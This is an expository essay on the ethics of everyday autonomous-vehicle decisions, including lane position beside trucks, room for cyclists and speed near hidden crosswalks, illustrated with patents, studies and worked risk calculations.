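# Moral judgment calls in the everyday driving of autonomous vehicles, and the limits of value alignment

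## What counts as a judgment call in driving

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. When an AV is in the middle lane of a highway between a large truck and a small car, its software has to choose a position within the lane. A sensible person could defend staying in the centre, edging away from the truck or edging away from the small car.

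Human drivers routinely decide, mostly without noticing, how much room to leave a cyclist, how far to slow beside a parked van, whether to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and whether to cut through a residential street. Each choice shifts a little risk, delay or nuisance from some people to others. When software does the driving, its developers have to make these choices in advance or train a system that ends up making them. This is a problem for both machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways, and value alignment, the task of making a machine's behaviour fit human values or intentions.

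### Three kinds of decision

The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed the truck and the small car in *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), an essay for the Washington think tank New America. He sorted the decisions of AI systems into three kinds. In uncontroversial decisions, the system does what people intended or expected, and no one has a real problem with it. Wrong decisions may result from a programming error, an unforeseen interaction between several programs, or an input designed to fool the system. The rest are judgment calls, which are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong because several options can be defended.

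Some driving decisions are uncontroversial, such as stopping at a red light, and others are clearly wrong. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from the state's freeways after its cars had strayed into work zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to object to that, and the remedy is to find the fault and fix it, whereas a judgment call involves no such fault.

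The border between the categories is less sharp than the labels suggest. Passing a cyclist with a hand's width to spare is wrong, and so is refusing ever to pass one on an empty road. Reasonable drivers use a range of distances between those extremes, and choosing a distance within that range is the judgment call. An "uncontroversial" decision is also not necessarily correct. Lin sets aside whether such decisions are objectively right, so a decision can leave that category simply because someone starts to object.

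Lin also gives a reason for holding software to a stricter standard than a human driver. People may forgive a driver who swerves into another car in an emergency, since panic leaves no room for forethought. When an AV makes the same swerve, its makers wrote or trained that behavior beforehand, and Lin compares it to premeditated injury. The comparison is too strong for lane position, where nobody means to hurt anyone, but there too the makers had time to think about what the car should do.

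### Where the choices arise

An AV's decisions fall into three levels. The route is the choice of streets for the whole trip. The manoeuvre is what the vehicle does over the next several seconds, such as overtaking, merging, giving way, or waiting behind a stopped van. The lowest level is the exact path and speed, which the software revises many times a second. In some newer systems, a single neural network turns camera images into steering, so the levels describe what the vehicle does, not separate parts of its code.

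The planner is the part of the software that chooses path and speed. Planners commonly use a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path, and pick the path with the lowest score. Closeness to an obstacle adds to the score, and harsh braking or lost time may too. Judgment calls arise at every level, and a choice at one level changes the choices below it. If the vehicle waits behind a cyclist, it no longer has to decide how closely to pass, but it does have to consider the patience of the drivers behind.

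Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of an injury is the same risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury a thousandth as bad. The measure is convenient for software, but it is also a moral position of sorts, since many people would refuse to treat the two as equal.

### The argument over trolley cases

Public debate about the ethics of AVs has mostly been about trolley cases rather than everyday driving. These are thought experiments in which someone must choose who is harmed, and every outcome is certain. In the usual AV version, the vehicle can either carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the comparison through press headlines from 2015 onwards and finds something like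 a hype cycle, in which early enthusiasm for the comparison was followed by experts warning against it.

One of four objections that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised in 2018 is that a trolley case needs two things that seldom occur together on a road: a collision that nobody can avoid, and enough control to choose who gets hit. If the vehicle's systems have failed badly enough to make a crash certain, the choice has probably gone too. If everything works and a pedestrian steps out, there may be time to choose at low speed, but the harms are then unequal, because the pedestrian might die while a passenger who hits a wall at that speed is only hurt. At a speed that would kill the passenger, there is hardly time to steer. Himmelreich does not rely on such crashes being rare, since rare crashes will happen over enough miles and the software will do something when they do.

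Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also recommends braking as the default in a crash. If they are right, the car can respond to an emergency without ranking victims, and most of the open choices come earlier, during normal driving.

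Himmelreich's other objections concern how verdicts about trolley cases could be used. The verdicts look like rules, but much of the software in an AV learns from examples and has no obvious place for a rule. They also address what an individual ought to do, whereas the question for a society is what arrangement people with different values can live under. They may also be poor evidence, because a verdict about one imagined crash need not apply to the next, principles for cases with known outcomes may not extend to cases with only probable ones, and intuitions about bizarre situations may not deserve much trust.

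Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that these objections misunderstand the purpose of trolley cases. Physicists use the ideal gas law, although no ideal gas exists, because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Similarly, an idealised crash can isolate one moral consideration. In one such case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A nearby AV can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the AV would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, presumably the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

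On uncertainty he uses the standard model of choice under risk. The best action is the one with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Here each ωᵢ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or stays put), cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the system assigns to it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome of action a in that world. Uncertainty adds terms to the sum but doesn't settle what u should measure, and Keeling claims that trolley cases help with that question.

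Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that the objection about learned software is decisive against these proposals. He also accepts that the values in an AV need broad public acceptance, but he denies that acceptance is enough, since a society could agree on an immoral rule.

So Keeling and Himmelreich disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keeling is right that a team cannot sensibly choose penalties without asking what deserves a penalty, and that imagined cases can expose a bad answer. Himmelreich is right that most of the remaining work is in everyday driving, since an engineer who knows that killing is worse than letting die still doesn't know how fast a car should pass a parked van.

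A verdict about what a car should do in a dilemma also doesn't settle how to design the car. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to fill much of the training data with unavoidable crashes, so that the car behaves correctly in them. The other points out that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and put it in crashes more often. If the second programmer is right, the best car overall may be one that occasionally hits five people instead of one. Both programmers are applying the principle behind the trolley verdict to the whole range of situations the car will meet, which is the choice designers actually face. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* objects on related grounds to using dilemmas as tests that a decision-making algorithm must pass, and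 calls this a misuse of thought experiments.

### Why ordinary driving needs an answer

Himmelreich argues for studying ordinary situations partly because software needs specific answers. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to "ease off a bit here", but a planner needs an exact speed, and the right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely people are to be walking in that neighbourhood at that hour. Copying human drivers does not solve the problem, because how readily they give way varies with the age, race and income of the people waiting to cross, and a system that learned from them would learn the same pattern. Pedestrians may also behave differently in front of a car that they know will stop.

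The other feature is scale. A habit that makes almost no difference to safety statistics when one driver has it is a policy when every vehicle in a fleet has it.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total at the end of March was a little over 220 million, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). That makes about 50 million miles in three months, or 200 million a year. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the cars meet one crossing with a blocked view per mile, and that a given approach speed carries a 1 in 100 million chance of injuring someone each time:

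200,000,000 crossings × 1/100,000,000 = 2 expected injuries a year

A slightly faster approach that doubles the chance of injury would raise the number of injuries from 2 to 4 a year. If it also saved half a second per crossing, it would save 100 million seconds of travel a year, or roughly 28,000 hours. Someone has to choose the approach speed, and that choice trades two injuries a year against those hours.

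No individual driver would ever see that trade-off. The same company statement equates 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving, which is less than 900,000 miles per lifetime. Fewer than one in fifty drivers with the faster habit would injure anyone at a blocked crossing in their lifetime.

The invented figures are also not too far from the real ones. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians in its 271.3 million miles, or about five for every 200 million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same 271.3 million miles. Two injuries more or fewer would be a large change in so low a total, though the fleet would remain far safer than human drivers under either setting.

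### Four sources of difficulty

People call a choice hard for several different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of difficulty may do nothing for another.

Driving decisions are often hard because the facts are uncertain. For example, the sensors may not show whether a child is standing behind a van. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects AVs to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the system never has complete information about the state of the world. It assigns probabilities to the possible states, picks actions for their expected reward over time, and revises the probabilities as observations come in. Better sensors and more driving reduce this uncertainty, though slowly. Even the operator may not know how risky a setting is. If injuries occur independently, a setting that causes an average of two a year will cause four or more in about one year out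 of seven by chance, and in those years it will look just like a riskier one.

Road users' interests would conflict even if everyone knew everything. The passenger wants to arrive, the cyclist wants room, and the driver behind doesn't want the AV to hold them up. Lowering one person's risk by raising another's is called a risk transfer, and it can happen even when the overall safety record is good. Hölzer points out that a system designed to minimise total crashes could still shift risk from people inside vehicles to vulnerable road users, those without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. More data will not resolve such a conflict, and might sharpen it by showing people what they stand to lose. Resolving it requires a rule about whose claim comes first.

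People can also disagree about values, even when they have nothing at stake. Suppose two officials accept the figures above. One thinks that saving 28,000 hours of other people's time is worth two injuries, each probably minor. The other thinks that no number of half-seconds, each too short for a passenger to notice, can outweigh a broken leg. Neither is mistaken about the facts or protecting a private interest. Himmelreich's demand for a political answer applies most strongly to this kind of disagreement, as does Keeling's warning that agreement alone does not make a rule good.

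The remaining possibility is that the options cannot be ranked. One person with all the facts, no stake in the outcome and settled values might still find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either, a relation the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Roff suggests that the values competing in AV design may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Nyholm reports a similar view from the philosopher Allen Wood, that in many trolley cases it is indeterminate what the agent should do. This is a problem for software because a cost function gives every path a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The function u in Keeling's formula has the same property. If the options have no ranking, the planner will still produce one from the formula.

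## Where to drive within the lane

An AV between a large truck and a small car can stay in the centre of its lane or move closer to either vehicle, and there is a reason for each choice. In his essay for New America, Lin says the AV could stay in the centre because there is no emergency to react to, or give the small car more room because it is more vulnerable than the truck. Giving a more vulnerable neighbour extra room seems like ordinary good manners when that neighbour is a motorcyclist or a cyclist, though it may sound odd when it is a small car.

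Other drivers also expect a vehicle to be near the centre of its lane, and a vehicle that stays there does not favour anyone on purpose. Moving away from the truck brings the AV closer to the small car but protects the AV's occupant from the worse of the two possible collisions.

A standard US freeway lane is 12 feet (3.66 m) wide and a car is about 1.9 m wide, which leaves less than 90 cm on each side.

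### What Google's patents describe

Google patented a method for choosing a car's position within its lane years before its cars carried passengers without a driver. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013) sets out the steps. Dolgov and Urmson were both engineers on the Google project that later became Waymo.

The software first finds everything nearby that might affect the AV's position, including vehicles ahead and behind, cyclists, pedestrians, guard rails and parked cars. It uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to classify each object and estimate its size, speed and place in its own lane. It then predicts when the AV will be alongside each object and where on the road the AV will be throughout that period, for example at every tenth of a second. A time buffer allows for changes of speed.

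Next, the software sets a sideways distance to keep from each object. It can look this up in a database that lists a distance for each type of object. Engineers might compile the database by observing human drivers or from official safety guidance. Moving objects get more room than fixed ones because they can do something unexpected. Trucks get more room than small cars because they "tend to wobble", which makes a crash more likely. Motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians get a lot of room because a collision with them would be more severe.

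The distances may not all fit on the available road, so the software also gives each one a weight. Suppose in three seconds the AV will have a fast motorcycle on its right and a bridge pillar on its left. The pillar cannot move sideways, so the motorcycle gets the larger weight and the larger gap. The software can treat the distance from a pedestrian as a hard constraint, which it must never break, and the distance from a guard rail or another small car as a soft one, which it may break within reason. If two minimum distances overlap, the software can keep one and break the other, or drive down the middle and break both.

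When an AV is between a small car and a truck or bus, Dolgov and Urmson have it drive closer to the small car. They also prioritize keeping a gap from a motorcycle over keeping one from a small car. It is less clear what their reasoning implies for an AV between a truck and a motorcycle. The truck is larger and may wobble, but a collision would be worse for the motorcyclist than for the truck driver. Someone would have to decide how to weigh the risk of the truck wobbling against the severity of the motorcyclist's injuries.

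Google obtained further patents on the idea. The 2014 patent, also titled *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, again covers the weights and the two sorts of constraint. The first claim of a later patent with the same title describes software that classifies a neighbouring vehicle as a motorcycle, car or truck and sets the distance based on its type.

A patent does not show what a deployed car does, because companies patent methods that they never use, and Dolgov and Urmson describe several alternatives for most of the steps. There is better evidence for BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system, though it is not an AV because a human driver must still watch the road. Ford tells owners that version 1.4 can shift subtly away from large vehicles in adjacent lanes. Although the car makes this shift by design, the same version reduces deviations from the lane centre by nearly 80%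 compared with the first version, according to Ford's *BlueCruise is Getting Better for Current Truck Owners* (2025).

Recent research on learned driving systems treats such shifts as a standard decision. In one scene from *DriveFoundry* (2026), a vehicle passes a market with a cyclist and several pedestrians on its left. The recommended decision is to nudge right within the lane, and the written reason is that this creates separation from them. Lin complains that developers often leave their judgments about risk unstated. A written reason improves on that, but this one doesn't specify how much separation is enough or how close the vehicle may come to something on the right to gain it.

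### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that the chance of hitting a neighbour is proportional to exp(−kd), where d is the distance to that neighbour and k is 5 per metre. Every extra 14 cm of distance then halves the chance. The AV starts midway between its two neighbours and shifts by x towards the one on the right. If S_left and S_right are the harms of a crash on each side, the expected harm is

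H(x) = c × [S_left × exp(−kx) + S_right × exp(kx)]

where c is the chance of hitting either neighbour from the midpoint. As x grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

x = ln(S_left/S_right) / (2k)

A negative answer means a shift to the left.

In the next example, the truck is on the left and the small car is on the right. A crash with the truck causes 2 units of harm to the AV's occupant and 0.1 to the truck driver. A crash with the small car causes 0.5 units to the occupant and 1 to the car's driver. The table shows rounded results for four aims, with c set to 1.

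| Aim: to minimise | Shift from midpoint | Crashes | Harm to AV occupant | Harm to truck driver | Harm to car driver | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | None | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Harm to the occupant | 14 cm towards car | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 4.05 |
| Harm to the others | 23 cm towards truck | 3.48 | 6.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 7.12 |
| Harm to everyone | 3 cm towards car | 2.03 | 2.28 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 3.55 |

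A planner that counts only harm to the occupant halves the chance of hitting the truck and doubles the chance of hitting the car. The occupant's expected harm falls by a fifth, and the car driver's doubles. A planner that counts only harm to other people more than doubles the occupant's expected harm, for a much smaller benefit to the others, and probably no one would pay to ride in it. Counting everyone equally leaves the AV almost in the centre of the lane. Compared with driving in the exact centre, total harm falls by only 1.4%, while the car driver's share of it rises by 18%.

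The shift depends on the logarithm of the ratio of harms, so doubling the harm on one side moves the AV by only 7 cm. People who disagree substantially about the weights may therefore choose fairly similar lane positions. The direction of the shift is more easily changed. If a crash with the truck caused the occupant 1.3 units of harm instead of 2, counting everyone would move the AV slightly towards the truck.

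Two simplifications in the example favour the centre. The first is that, at the same distance, a crash with the truck is as likely as a crash with the car. If the truck's wobble makes a crash with it twice as likely, the position with the fewest crashes is 7 cm towards the car, and the position with the least harm to everyone is 10 cm towards it.

The midpoint between an AV's neighbours is not always the centre of its lane. Suppose an AV 1.9 m wide is driving between a truck 2.5 m wide and a car 1.9 m wide, each in the centre of its own lane. The gap between the AV and the truck is then 30 cm smaller than the gap between the AV and the car. To make the gaps equal, the AV has to move 15 cm towards the car. A developer who wants the AV to "stay in the middle" must therefore decide whether that means the middle of the lane or the midpoint between its neighbours.

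### Does the shift treat small cars unfairly?

The transport researcher Noah Goodall makes the best-known objection to moving away from the truck. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) argues that, over millions of miles, the AVs' lane positions would lead to slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers than for drivers of small cars. This transfers risk "from one party to another, without anyone's consent". Goodall grants that this may be legal, but thinks it seems unfair.

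Goodall supposes that the patent favours the small car's side because a crash there would be less severe. Dolgov and Urmson's stated reason, that trucks wobble, is easier to defend. A developer who gives unsteady vehicles more room is trying to prevent collisions, whereas one who moves the car towards the lighter vehicle to make a crash less severe is choosing which vehicle to risk hitting. In both cases, however, the driver of the small car is left with the same smaller gap.

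Goodall's second argument concerns discrimination in following distance. An AV might keep further back from vehicles that do unusual damage to whatever they hit, which are mostly heavy ones. Over time, its crashes would then disproportionately involve small, cheap cars. If people on low incomes own most of those cars, the policy could look discriminatory even though its only aim was safety.

The argument is stronger for lane position than for following distance. An AV can drop further back from heavy vehicles without following small cars any more closely, and small cars then make up a larger share of its crashes mainly because it has fewer crashes with heavy vehicles. Within a lane, every centimetre the AV moves away from a truck on one side brings it a centimetre closer to a small car on the other, so the small car's driver is worse off in absolute terms.

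Goodall leaves open the factual question of whether the burden falls on poorer people. An old pickup truck can be both heavy and cheap, and some small cars are expensive. Answering the question would require ownership and income data as well as crash records, and the answer could differ between cities.

He also borrows seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The questions include whether the exposed people benefit, have any say and have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from their exposure. The driver of the small car gets nothing from the shift, has no say in it and probably doesn't know about it, while the company that chose it gains by protecting its own customer.

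The objection about consent also applies to driving in the centre of the lane. The driver of the small car didn't agree to that position either, and in the table it also produces a particular distribution of harm, with 2.50 for the AV's occupant, 1.00 for the car driver and 0.10 for the truck driver. Whether a shift counts as a transfer depends on the baseline. Moving 15 cm away from a wide truck takes room from the small car if the baseline is the centre of the lane, but only gives both neighbours the same room if the baseline is equal gaps.

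Human drivers do not always keep to the centre of their lane. Delpiano, Herrera and Coeymans (2015), in *Characteristics of lateral vehicle interaction*, used three sets of recorded trajectories to compare the lane positions of vehicles with and without another vehicle alongside. The neighbouring vehicle changed the position by more than 5 cm on average, and the effect seemed to increase with speed.

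The clearest evidence on trucks comes from *Lateral Displacement and Distance of Vehicles in Freeway Overtaking Scenario* (2025), a study of 34,404 vehicles filmed by drone on two Chinese freeways. Drivers made some room for trucks. When a car was beside a truck, their centres were generally further apart than those of two cars side by side, but not by enough to make up for the truck's extra width, so the gap between their bodies was smaller. The lanes were 3.75 m wide, and most pairs of vehicles had centres further apart than that, so they could not both have been in the centre of their lanes. Speed made almost no difference to the gap between vehicles of ordinary car width, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding, though the two studies measured different things.

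Drivers also move away from oncoming vehicles. In *I Also Care in Manual Driving*, Rossner, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) had 46 people drive on straight rural roads in a simulator. When traffic approached, the drivers moved about 10 to 15 cm towards the roadside, and they reacted more to trucks than to cars that were in the middle of the oncoming lane. These shifts are about as large as the 14 cm in the example, although a simulator cannot reproduce the gust of air from a real truck.

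A common driving practice is not necessarily fair, but the evidence counts against the idea that a centred AV would preserve the status quo while a shifted one would impose something new on other drivers. It also suggests that neighbouring drivers react. In the Chinese study, vehicles tended to move away from a vehicle that had just passed them, so a small-car driver may regain some of the lost gap. The example leaves this out because it assumes that neighbouring vehicles keep their position in the lane.

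When human drivers edge away from trucks, the practice is roughly reciprocal, because each driver is sometimes the one edging away and sometimes the one in the small car on the other side. When an AV fleet does the same, someone who drives a small car and never rides in an AV bears the added risk without ever getting the protection. This is a better reason for concern than the lack of consent, which no lane position could remedy.

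Goodall thinks the public might accept AVs shifting away from the centre of the lane if developers explained how the software apportions risk and why, and he does not conclude that AVs must stay in the centre. He favours explicit risk calculations, such as the table of penalties in another Google patent, partly because investigators could trace them after a crash and adjust the values. A company that counts its own passenger four times as heavily as the driver alongside would have to justify that weighting. Developers can explain their calculations without anyone's consent, and surveys about lane position can then show whether people accept the explanation.

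### How much room to give a cyclist

There is little doubt that a cyclist is more vulnerable than the people in a car, so the judgment call is mostly about how much room to leave. Many legislatures have set a minimum distance, but these minimums differ, and so does the room that drivers actually leave.

Since March 2023, Austrian law has required drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m in urban areas and 2 m in rural ones. In *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance*, Fian, Hauger and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,399 passes that volunteers recorded with ultrasonic sensors on their bicycles. The average gap was 1.44 m in urban areas and 1.59 m in rural ones. About 40% of the urban passes and 19% of the rural passes met the legal distance. The records begin in July 2021, so some of the passes predate the law. The volunteers also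 chose their own routes and had to press a button to confirm each pass, and both may have affected which passes got into the data.

Drivers in the Australian Capital Territory complied much more often, but with a lower standard. The rule there requires a gap of more than 1 m on roads with a limit of up to 60 km/h, and 1.5 m on faster ones, so a gap of 1.4 m on a city street is legal in Canberra but illegal in Vienna. For the Centre for Automotive Safety Research's *Evaluation of bicycle passing distances in the ACT*, 23 cyclists recorded 16,476 passes over four weeks during the rule's trial. On the slower roads, 2.7% of drivers broke the rule, and the average gap was 1.85 m. The lower threshold only partly explains the better compliance, because the Australian drivers also left about 40 cm more room on average than drivers in Austrian towns.

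A smaller study, *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), found an average gap of 1.69 m over 96 passes in urban traffic. A third of the gaps were under five feet (1.52 m), and the closest was 88 cm. The sensor registered only the 96 of 315 overtaking vehicles that came within its range, so the average for all 315 was probably larger.

A system that learned how much room to give cyclists from drivers in Austrian towns would learn to break Austrian law more often than not. Programming in the local legal minimum avoids this. Waymo's cars are supposed to leave at least three feet (91 cm), and often more, according to Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation*. Three feet is the legal minimum in Tempe, Arizona, where Waymo describes one of its cars moving into the far lane to pass a group of cyclists. In Austrian towns the minimum is 150 cm.

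A legal minimum still leaves the AV to choose how much more space to give, and human practice is a doubtful guide to that as well. *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations* reviews research in which an oncoming vehicle influenced overtaking more than speed or lane width did, and made drivers pass closer to the cyclist. Those drivers protected themselves from a head-on crash by putting the cyclist at greater risk. They could have slowed down and waited a few seconds instead, an option the AV between the truck and the car may not have.

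It is less certain whether drivers adjust the gap to the individual cyclist. The psychologist Ian Walker reported in 2007, from sensors on his own bicycle, that drivers passed him more closely when he wore a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, a re-analysis of his data, disputes this. AV developers have to decide whether their software should make such adjustments. If a helmet halved the harm of a crash, the formula above would put the AV 7 cm closer to a cyclist with a helmet than to one without. Goodall raises the same problem with a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom has a helmet. If the car is programmed to minimise harm, it will always hit the one who took precautions. Many people would find that unfair, and Goodall suggests that it may be better to leave some information out of the calculation. A planner that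 uses only broad categories, such as cyclist, car and truck, would leave out whether someone is wearing a helmet.

Often, the AV cannot leave a cyclist enough room by moving within its lane. Suppose a cyclist rides so close to the edge of the road that the traffic-side end of the handlebar is only 0.5 m from it. Austrian law requires 1.5 m of clearance in urban areas, and a car may be 1.9 m wide, so passing takes 3.9 m, which is more than the width of even a 3.75 m freeway lane. If the line to the left is solid, the AV has to cross it, pass too closely or stay behind the bicycle.

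## How much to slow down when the view is blocked

A parked van hides part of a crosswalk as an AV approaches at 50 km/h. Someone may be about to step out from behind the van, and the AV has to set its speed before its sensors can show whether anyone is there. Usually no one is, unlike when an AV overtakes a cyclist and can detect the person it might hurt.

Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. In an article for The Conversation, he recalls being surprised that they spent their lab meetings on how a self-driving car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was an easy question. The question is hard because a car going faster than walking pace cannot always avoid a child who runs out at the last second, and nobody wants to travel everywhere at walking pace.

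General advice to be cautious doesn't help much, because a car's planning software has to set a specific speed. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye, which makes driving software, lists several rules, including being cautious where visibility is limited. He says that company simulations produced no accidents when every driver followed the rules. He also says the same software can drive a sports car more aggressively than a minivan. If that setting affects the approach to a crosswalk, the risk to a pedestrian hidden behind a van will depend on which model the car's owner bought.

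### Stopping distance and probability

To turn "cautious" into a speed, the planner has to know how far the car will travel before it stops. That is the distance it covers while the brakes respond, plus the braking distance:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) uses a delay of half a second for its test car, with 2 m/s² for comfortable braking and 9 m/s² as the limit of the tyres. The table applies these values to four speeds. The last column assumes that a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead and the car brakes as hard as it can.

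| Speed | Hardest stop | Comfortable stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.5 m | 10.5 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | 8.0 m | 21.5 m | Stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 12.4 m | 36.4 m | 10 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 17.7 m | 55.2 m | 36 km/h |

At 30 km/h the AV stops 4 m short of the pedestrian, but at 50 km/h it hits them at a speed that could kill them. No speed above a crawl is safe for every pedestrian, though, because someone can step out 2 m ahead.

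The planner therefore needs a probability that someone is there, which it revises as the view opens. Suppose it starts at 1 in 100, and a hidden person could equally well be anywhere in the hidden area. If a share s of that area comes into view and is empty, the new probability is

p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With half the area in view and nobody seen there, p′ is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.995, or about 1 in 200. A pair of shoes visible under the van would raise it sharply. Most of the area comes into view only when the car is close. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 m a second, so it has to choose a speed while its estimate still depends mainly on the starting figure.

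That figure is an assumption, and so is the speed at which a hidden person might emerge. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* sets out the assumptions a developer needs to choose a speed past parked vehicles. It describes the resulting risk as one that developers can reduce but never eliminate.

### The Stanford crosswalk planner

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a planner for almost exactly this scene, in which a large vehicle hides a crosswalk on a two-lane campus road. The planner uses a partially observed Markov decision process, the method Roff expects AVs to rely on. It treats the car's speed and its position along a 60 m path as known, and it maintains a probability that a pedestrian is crossing because that is uncertain.

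A simulated lidar divides the road ahead into squares, three to the metre, and marks each one as free, occupied or unobservable. After each step, the planner updates its probability using the number of unobservable squares and any sighting of a pedestrian, then sets the car's speed to between 0 and 100% of the desired speed, in increments of 10 percentage points.

The rewards contain the value judgments. The car gets 100 points for reaching the end of the path. It loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 for driving faster than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) without seeing a pedestrian in the crosswalk. Thornton explains the purpose of each number but derives none of them from data on injuries or delay.

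In a first set of simulations, Thornton compared this planner with two others. An "oracle" that was always given the pedestrian's position drove round the parked vehicle and yielded. A simple baseline slowed down in proportion to how much of its view was blocked, then sped up as the view opened and narrowly missed the hidden pedestrian. Thornton's planner slowed to about 2 m/s behind the parked vehicle and got stuck, because at that speed its steering software planned only a short distance ahead and couldn't find a path around the obstacle. Thornton called the behaviour too conservative.

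An engineering fault caused part of the problem, but the planner's assumptions probably contributed. It started by treating all states as equally likely, which meant even odds that somebody was crossing. Thornton also used an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will be gone at the next step. A planner like this never slows down or edges out just to see better, though human drivers do so all the time. By contrast, Goodall describes a Google patent with an example in which a truck hides a traffic light from an AV, and the AV weighs the better view from the next lane against the small risk of a crash in moving there.

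*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) continued the work by translating the values of safety, legality and mobility into engineering specifications and testing the resulting speed controller in an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), supervised by co-author J. Christian Gerdes, adds a second round of design and testing. The method is to revise the first specifications after seeing how the car behaves, which seems sensible given the results of the first simulations.

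Gerdes also worked with Kapania, whose team rebuilt the Stanford planner as a rival to their own. They wrote its reward as a sum:

r = g_legality + g_safety + g_efficient + g_smooth

The first two terms encourage the car to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The third rewards speed when no one is crossing, and the last discourages abrupt changes in acceleration. Kapania and colleagues' own controller had four modes (drive on, yield, brake hard, speed up) and did not yield until a pedestrian started to move. They simulated 750 crossings with each method, with a speed limit of only 4.5 m/s and the pedestrian in plain view. Both methods kept a safe distance. The Stanford planner slowed down even for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, in case they changed their minds. Kapania and colleagues counted it as a gain in efficiency that their controller did not slow down for them.

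Whether waiting to slow down is a gain depends on whose efficiency counts. According to Toyota's *How vehicles talk to pedestrians*, drivers begin to brake earlier and further away for a pedestrian than for a stop sign, which signals that they mean to stop. The slowing that looks wasted in the simulation may be how a hesitant pedestrian knows it is safe to cross. A controller also can't wait for a pedestrian to move before it slows down if a parked van hides the pedestrian.

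### What a few seconds are worth

Driving 60 m takes 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 30 km/h, so slowing down costs about 2.9 seconds. Economists compare such a delay with a risk of death by pricing both. The value of a statistical life is the amount that a society will spend to prevent one expected death when the risk is spread thinly over many people. Slowing pays when it reduces the chance of a death by more than

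(people delayed × delay × value of time) / value of a statistical life

If time is worth $20 an hour and a statistical life $13 million, the 2.9-second delay costs each person 1.6 cents. With only one person delayed, slowing down breaks even if it lowers the chance of a death by about 1.2 in a billion per pass. If ten people in the cars behind also lose 2.9 seconds, the break-even reduction rises to about 14 in a billion.

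Using the current federal figures makes little difference. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 per person-hour and $13.7 million per statistical life, both in 2024 dollars. Goodall reports that the department used $13.30 and $9.4 million in 2015.

| Assumptions | Break-even for one person | Break-even for eleven people |
|---|---|---|
| $20 and $13 million | 1.2 in a billion | 1.4 in 100 million |
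| Federal figures, 2015 | 1.1 in a billion | 1.2 in 100 million |
| Federal figures, 2026 | 1.3 in a billion | 1.4 in 100 million |
| The same, with time to brake and speed up | 1.8 in a billion | 1.9 in 100 million |

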